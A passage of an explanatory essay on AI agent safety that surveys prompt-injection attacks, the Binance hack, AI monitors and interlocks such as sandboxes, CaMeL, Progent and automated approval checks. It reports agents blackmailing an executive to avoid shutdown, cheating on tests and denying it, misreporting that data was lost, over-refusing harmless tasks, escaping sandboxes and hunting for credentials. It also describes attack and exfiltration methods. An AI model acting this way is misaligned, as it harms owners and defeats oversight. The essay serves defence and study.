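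Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public safety tests that the security start-up launched in December 2026, gives some idea of how well models resist. In its November competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get models to break their rules, and 2.8 percent succeeded. The hardest model to break, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, gave way in 0.3 percent of attempts. That sounds safe, but an attacker can usually try again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be

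1 − (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 26 percent,

and in 1,000 attempts it would be about 95 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and developers block attacks they have seen. Gray Swan's competitions also include users who try to talk a model out of its own rules, so the figures don't apply to prompt injection alone. For prompt injection, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 percent of the time, while Google's newest models were among the strongest.

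The largest theft to involve a victim's own AI was in late October 2026, when North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames "vibe coding", which means making software by describing it to an AI, though the connection is fairly weak. In June an engineer who wanted to install an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advert and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the hackers had learned who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold and send its coins.

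In September the hackers lured another engineer into a fake job interview and a coding "assignment" that infected a work computer. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the next steps, based on Binance's own report. On 20 October the hackers used the infected computer to reach an internal AI tool, then used that tool to take over two more engineers' computers. One of these contained a token for deploying software, which the hackers used on 29 October to launch a malicious program. The wallets sent out the coins in about four minutes.

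This hijacking may not have involved a prompt injection. Neither Landymore nor Muncaster mentions one, and Binance does not specify in its published account what the hackers asked the tool to do. The hackers were working from an employee's computer, so the tool may have carried out what looked like an authorised request. If so, a model that spotted every stranger's instruction in emails would not have helped. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the tool could reach more than it should have.

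Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, points out in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the rest of the attack used familiar methods: "None of it required a model." Segal thinks the new part was that the victim had an AI for the attackers to use. That seems right, although stolen credentials and a token with too many permissions contributed at least as much to the damage.

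### Believing the agent's report

After Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database, it told him that the data could not be recovered, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that restored earlier versions, including the database. Replit did recover the data, but an owner who had accepted the agent's claim might have abandoned records that could still be recovered. Lemkin also complained of made-up reports and user data (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025).

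Lemkin was in the same position as the captain of the *Vincennes*, who acted on a spoken report that a nearby console contradicted. The database and the manual were independent of the agent's account, and he could have checked either in minutes. There may be no quick way to check a longer task. Someone who asks an agent to review 10,000 documents can't confirm that it did so without rereading many of them.

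Asking an agent whether it did the work properly is an unreliable check. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave five leading models a set of cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Such false answers may not be deliberate lies, since models also make things up when nothing is at stake, but they mislead the owner either way.

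### Blackmail in an invented company

The strongest early evidence that models might act against their owners without being told to came from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, tested 16 models from several developers as the email agent of an invented company. In the main version, the researchers told the model to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails it read revealed that Kyle, an executive who wanted to change the company's direction, would shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day, and that he was having an affair. Nobody suggested using this information. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times per model and counted how often the model threatened to expose Kyle unless the shutdown was called off.

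Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. When the researchers removed both the plan to replace the model and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then sent the threat, so neither a misunderstanding nor a hijacking explains what they did. Telling the models not to endanger people or exploit personal affairs made blackmail less common but did not stop it. In a more extreme scenario, an executive was trapped in a room with too little oxygen, and most of the models were willing to cancel the emergency alert.

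Critics called the scenarios contrived, and the researchers largely agreed. They had placed the affair and the shutdown close together in a short set of emails and left the model few other ways to pursue its goal. They also knew of no real agent that had behaved this way. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, made a broader criticism by comparing research on scheming AI with the ape-language studies of the 1960s and 1970s. In those studies, researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and often worked without proper controls.

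Anthropic's experiment did have a control, but the objection still limits what we can conclude from its rates. A model that blackmails in 96 percent of runs of one scenario might do so in almost none of the situations that real companies put it in. But Opus 4 does not seem to have been playing along with an obvious fiction, since it blackmailed 55.1 percent of the time when its written reasoning treated the situation as real, and only 6.5 percent of the time when it wrote that it was probably in a test.

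Anthropic has reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, avoids blackmail in this test completely. This is progress, but a famous test becomes less informative once developers can train against it. Newer models also recognise more often that they are being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals that represent being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

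An unstaged incident in July 2026 provided better evidence. OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, in an environment that was supposed to be offline. Faisal reports that they escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

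No outsider was steering these agents, and OpenAI clearly did not want them to go beyond the test environment. But they were pursuing a high score and showed no sign of hostility to OpenAI. This is the real case closest to Hamilton's drone, which also attacked whatever stood between it and its points.

The following month, the AI Security Institute reported that agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions online during its safety tests (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). One agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*. Safety tests are weak evidence of how often an ordinary office would see such behaviour, but these results make it harder to dismiss the 2025 results as a product of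 one odd story about an affair.

### How often agents cheat

Cheating by AI agents is not rare outside experiments, though blackmail is rare or absent. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. According to Faisal, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

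| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance, but small differences may not mean much, because the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

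The percentages are averages over 25 chosen scenarios, so they don't show how often agents cheat in everyday work. If a company's tasks resembled the scenarios, even the best model would cheat eight times in every 1,000 runs. The percentages also don't measure how much harm the cheating does or how well a model resists hijacking, where the ranking is quite different.

Results depend heavily on the task, too. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, a study by the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges. With no instruction about cheating, the models appeared to pass 41.5 percent of the time but solved only 26.1 percent of the challenges honestly. Cheating therefore accounted for

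(41.5 − 26.1) / 41.5 ≈ 37 percent

of the passes. Anyone who trusted the pass rate would have overestimated the models' skill, in some cases by a factor of five.

Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. The sternest version included a list of forbidden behaviour and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the tendency to cheat from 33 percent to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed by cheating, and four cheated more often after a warning than without one.

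## What interlocks can be built for AI agents, and how well do they work?

A model can disregard even a stern warning, so an interlock for an AI agent has to be in the software around the model. The software that carries out the agent's tool calls can block a call regardless of what the model has written, much as a firing cutout stops a gun from firing even when its crew has ordered it to.

### Limits on where an agent can act

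The simplest limit is a credential that grants very little access. A company can create one that works for a single database, allows reading but not deletion, and expires after an hour. If the agent tries to use it for anything else, the database rejects the request. The token that PocketOS's agent found had no such limits.

Giving an agent a credential with limited access helps only if the agent can't find one with broader access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that hit a login error partway through a task and began searching settings files for other access tokens. Many developers therefore run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment containing only the files and network connections they choose.

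Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains the sandbox for Cowork, its agent for office work. The agent runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own file system. These commands can reach only the folder the user picks, which can be read-only or allow changes but not deletions. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine. The agent gets a session token with reduced permissions, and cancelling it doesn't affect the user's own access.

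In a February 2026 security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee by email to paste a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt contained ordinary-looking setup steps and an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 tries. Training it to ignore strangers didn't help, because the instruction came from its own user. A sandbox that blocked either the credentials file or the outside address would have prevented the theft.

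Sandboxes can fail too. Cowork's network filter allowed connections to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs. Outsiders showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could exploit this. The file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's own Anthropic access key, and the agent used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The filter checked which server received the files but not whose account. Like *Tang*'s arming gear, it correctly measured a stand-in for the real danger. Anthropic's filter now also requires each request to carry the session's own token.

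A sandbox can make an agent more convenient to use. When Anthropic added one to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84 percent, because the agent no longer had to ask before actions that could do little harm. But a sandbox also blocks work that needs something outside it. Early versions of Cowork, which ran in a virtual machine, became unusable whenever the machine failed to start, and companies' security software couldn't inspect what happened inside it. Anthropic warns in its documentation that any sandbox with a network connection can still leak whatever the agent can read.

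### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

A sandbox doesn't distinguish between a command that serves the owner's task and one that a stranger's email prompted. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is designed to keep the two apart. It builds on a 2023 design by Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection. Willison explains how CaMeL works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

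Suppose an owner types, "Tell Bob that tomorrow's meeting is at ten. His address is in my notes." A planning model, which receives only this request, writes a short program:

```
notes = read_notes()
address = extract("Bob's address", notes)
send_email(to=address, text="The meeting is at ten")
```

Ordinary software runs the program line by line. For the second line, it calls another model, the quarantined model, which has no tools and only reads the notes and returns an address. The planning model never receives the notes or the address. The software also tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against the owner's rules, such as a rule that email may go only to trusted addresses.

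If an attacker adds a line to the notes telling the assistant to send every file to Eve, nothing happens, because the program has no step for sending files and the planning model never reads the line. A subtler line might give Eve's address as Bob's new one, and the quarantined model may return it. But the tag shows that the address came from the notes, and Eve is not on the trusted list, so the software blocks the email or asks the owner. Willison's earlier design, which had the two models but no tags, would have sent the email.

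This protection can work even if neither model recognises an attack, but it depends on good rules, which somebody has to write and maintain. If the rules often require the owner's permission, the owner may start approving everything.

The standard test for such systems is *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, team chat, banking and travel, with malicious instructions planted in some of the data. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent. None of the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. Tokens are the fragments of text that AI companies usually charge for.

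In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models and with teams of agents, in which a coordinator hands parts of the task to specialists. The last column of the table is for multi-CaMeL, their extension of CaMeL to teams.

| Model | Attacks succeeding, unprotected | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL | Tasks done, unprotected | Tasks done, CaMeL | Tasks done, multi-CaMeL |
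|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

GPT-4.1 completed only about half as many tasks with CaMeL as without it, while the two strongest models' scores fell much less. Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. It may have associated the well-known test with attacks. On the tasks it accepted, CaMeL reduced its score from 91.1 to 84.4 percent.

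GPT-5.5 resisted every attack on its own, so CaMeL prevented nothing in this test and lowered the model's task completion rate by 13 percentage points. But the test uses a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger ones have succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition. The better argument for CaMeL is that a planted instruction can't add a step to the agent's plan, however an attacker words it. Owners of agents that handle money may find this protection worth completing fewer tasks.

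A few attacks still got through because the agents worked in teams. In one demonstration, a user asked the agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, a workplace chat service. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to send the applicants' details to an outside address too. The database agent and the coordinator both treated the planted text as data. But the coordinator then pasted the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent, whose planning model treated the whole instruction as trusted and added an email to the attacker. The team was unsafe even though each agent had followed CaMeL's design. Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels and rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. No attack in the test succeeded against it.

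CaMeL's greatest weakness is that it must plan before it has read anything. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan along the way. It adds 60 tasks that all do, for instance because a checkout page tells the shopper to log in first. CaMeL, which forbids such changes, completed none of the new tasks with any of the four models for which the paper gives detailed results. Without any defense, three of those models completed 52 to 60 percent. CaMeL is still useful for routine jobs whose steps, including any alternatives, the planner can set out in advance.

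### Rules for each tool call

Other systems let the agent change its plan but check each step. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes rules that specify which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. An agent summarising an inbox might be allowed to read emails and post to its owner's Slack account. Ordinary code then blocks everything else, including sending email.

In Progent, a language model drafts these rules from the owner's request and revises them as the agent gathers information. A planted instruction could make this model loosen them, so a logic program compares each revision with the previous rules. Stricter rules take effect at once, but looser ones need approval. On AgentDojo, only 6 percent of revisions needed it. Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent with little loss of usefulness, even though the researchers had every loosening approved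 automatically.

Progent did much worse on other tests. Agents using it completed 3 to 25 percent of the open-ended tasks in *AgentDyn*, compared with 10 to 60 percent without it, because it had more tools to cover and often blocked ones the task needed. *INFUSE* (2026), a study of prompt injection, adapted Progent's rules to a coding agent that types free-form commands. Usefulness fell by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models measured, and security didn't measurably improve. This is probably because a command line offers many ways to do the same thing, so a list of permitted commands long enough to work with is too long to protect much. The *INFUSE* result may not hold for Progent's original form.

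*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets people write the rules that constrain an agent. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the software asks the owner whether to proceed. Another condition detects destructive commands, such as those that delete files. In a test of coding agents, rules like these prevented unsafe actions in over 90 percent of cases, with delays measured in milliseconds. When a language model wrote the rules, they caught 87 percent of the risky code.

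Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so a forgotten rule may leave the owner's task unfinished. In AgentSpec, a forgotten rule may lead to the loss of the owner's data, because AgentSpec allows any call that no rule stops. This default has the same weakness as the Aegis check for friendly replies.

The good scores also come mostly from fixed sets of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues note that earlier defences, which tried to recognise malicious text, looked nearly perfect on such tests until attackers adapted to them. Systems that check actions with ordinary code should be harder to beat, but they have faced much less testing against attackers who adapt.

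### Making changes wait

An owner can also let an agent act but delay the effect. In a trial run, a database counts the records a command would delete without deleting them. In a staged change, the agent edits a copy, and someone compares the copy with the original before it goes live. A service can hide deleted records for 30 days before erasing them.

Programmers already keep a version history of their projects, which makes an agent's coding mistakes relatively easy to correct. In its automatic mode, Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside a project without a separate safety check, because the user can review the edits later in that history.

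Staging may also make human review more careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39 percent of Claude Code's plans but only 3 percent of its requests to approve single actions. The comparison is imperfect because people have more reasons to reject a plan than a routine command, but a whole plan also gives them more to judge.

Backups help only if the agent can't destroy them too, as an agent did at PocketOS. A safer arrangement lets the agent's account create backups but not change or delete them. With a backup every T hours, a deletion at a random moment loses T/2 hours of work on average, or 12 hours with nightly backups. If the backup service keeps each backup for 30 days, corruption that nobody notices for 31 days will be in every remaining copy.

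These measures take up storage and time but barely limit what an agent can finish. The evidence for them comes mostly from incidents, such as Replit's recovery of Lemkin's database, rather than controlled tests. They also can't help with actions that nobody can reverse, such as leaking a password or making most cryptocurrency payments. A compulsory delay on large transfers might have given Binance time to stop the theft, but it would have delayed honest customers too.

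### A second key

The most obvious second key is a person who approves each risky action. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93 percent of requests for permission, and by August 2026 the rate had risen to 97 percent. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent.

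Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one of the ordinary approval requests in a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The share fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly, since it was about to make an automated check the default. But neither point easily explains why testers refused less often later in a session.

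Many users switch off permission checks to avoid the requests, much as factory workers bypass the machine guards that interrupt them most. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Anthropic's automated check uses a second model to approve or block the agent's commands. This model receives the user's messages and the commands, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decisions, and instructions planted in material the agent reads don't reach it directly. The check blocked 937 of the experiment's 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent.

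The human testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about

0.136 × 116 ≈ 16.

The numbers are small, but people and the model generally seem to notice the same obvious dangers. Adding a tired reviewer after the automated check would have raised the total only from 937 to 943.

The check did somewhat worse on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and an earlier version of the check missed 17 percent of them. In those misses, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. It also wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions, though an agent can usually find another way to continue after a false alarm.

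How much such a check adds also depends on the agent. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, all 720 prompt-injection attempts against recent Claude models failed with the check on. Only 0.09 percent succeeded with it off, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19 percent of the attacks succeeded when the model had full access, and 5.8 percent succeeded with OpenAI's own automated reviewer.

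Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That review is most useful when the person has information that doesn't come from the agent. A database service could message the owner directly with the database's name and the number of customer records it contains. The owner could then check the request without relying on the agent's description, whereas the captain of the *Vincennes* relied on his crew's. To avoid fatiguing owners, the service would have to send such messages only for rare and irreversible actions.

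### Cutting the power or the network

A cutoff doesn't need the agent's cooperation if it acts on something the agent depends on, such as its computer, its network connection or its credentials. Summer Yue's messages failed to stop OpenClaw because they went to the agent itself. Cowork enforces two of its six isolation measures from outside the virtual machine, so those two would still work if the agent took full control of it.

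Claude Code also has an automatic cutoff that stops the agent after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and prompts a person to decide what to do. If nobody is there, it ends the program. A nuclear strong link is much stricter and locks after a single wrong event.

Manual cutoffs are often too slow. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Switching off an agent also doesn't recall a command it has already sent. An automatic limit on deletions, enforced by the database, works at the point where the data would be deleted. Stopping an agent halfway through a job can also leave only some of its changes made, unless the database groups related changes so that either all take effect or none do.

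### One database, several safeguards

Suppose a company has a test database with 2,000 invented customers and a live one with 400,000 real ones. It asks an agent to clean up the test database, but the agent's credential opens both. The agent might name the live database by mistake. Or an outdated settings file might point the name "test" to the live database, so the agent's command would look correct.

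| Safeguard | Agent names the live database | "Test" leads to the live database |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to touch only the test database | May not help | Doesn't help |
| Credential for the test database only | Stops it | Stops it |
| Sandbox with a connection to both | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
| Sandbox with no route to the live database | Stops it | Stops it |
| CaMeL without a rule on deletion | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
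| Rule allowing deletion only in "test" | Stops it | Doesn't help |
| Person who sees only the command | May notice | Unlikely to notice |
| Person who gets the record count from the database | Likely to notice | Likely to notice |
| Database limit of 5,000 deletions | Stops it | Stops it |
| Separate backup | Allows recovery | Allows recovery |
| Manual cutoff | Probably too late | Probably too late |

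The narrow credential works in both cases because the live database itself rejects it. A rule about the name "test" checks only a label, which may be wrong. The deletion limit works because the live database has far more records, but only if the database counts them before deleting any. The limit would fail if the live database were small, or if the agent could split the job into many commands that the database counted separately.

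CaMeL doesn't help here because there is no attacker. The planning model has either written the wrong program or written the right one while relying on a misleading name. If a record in the test database had contained a planted instruction to delete the live one, CaMeL would have prevented the agent from following it.

An AgentSpec rule against destructive commands would trigger in both cases, but it would also trigger throughout the legitimate cleanup, which consists of deletions. The owner might have approved dozens of harmless commands before the dangerous one arrived.

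The narrow credential also doesn't make the agent less useful here, since cleaning a test database never requires access to the live one. But someone has to create the credential properly. Anthropic reports that when an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the automated check stopped it.

### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

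An AI agent may search for a way round its sandbox, unlike a torpedo with a depth switch. Anthropic says that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to block. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

This makes failure rates from random faults misleading. Suppose one of 10,000 possible routes out of a sandbox is open. A random error would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting it, but an agent that tested 200 different routes an hour would find it within 50 hours. Persistence doesn't defeat every barrier, though. A properly built database will reject any request that the agent's credential doesn't cover, however the agent words it, so the agent would have to find a flaw or a credential with more access.

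Harm also can't be measured the way a torpedo's heading can. A torpedo that turns back before its search begins is almost certainly faulty, but the same command to send an email can be helpful if the owner asked for it and theft if a stranger did. Software that tries to tell the two apart has to make an identity judgement about who is giving the order and what the owner meant.

Agents may also write the code that restricts them. Language models draft Progent's rules and CaMeL's plans, and Peters-Gill and colleagues used AI coding assistants to build multi-CaMeL. They acknowledge that CaMeL's software can lose track of where a value came from in some programs, the kind of flaw a reviewer could easily miss. A coding agent with access to its own settings could loosen them directly.

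Owners can reduce this risk by storing the guard's code and settings where the agent can't change them. They can also keep the final check simple, as Progent does by using a logic program to detect looser rules. But if the same model wrote both the agent's code and the check, one misunderstanding could affect both.

The best reply to these objections is that an interlock can measure access, spending and deletion instead of harm. A payment service can count money, a database can count records, and a network can record where data went. These measurements are much more like reading a torpedo's depth than guessing intentions. If the payment service enforces a spending limit of £200 a day, the limit holds whether the agent is mistaken, hijacked or cheating. Limits enforced this way could have prevented the deletions at Replit and PocketOS.

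Interlocks don't prevent harm that stays within their limits. An agent allowed to spend £200 a day can waste £73,000 a year. It can also write faulty code, give bad advice, or send private information to someone it is allowed to email. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent doesn't cover attacks that change only what an agent writes. CaMeL can't guarantee that a summary is true either, because the quarantined model may repeat a false claim planted in the document. The owner could then pay a false invoice because of that summary, even though the agent made no forbidden tool call.
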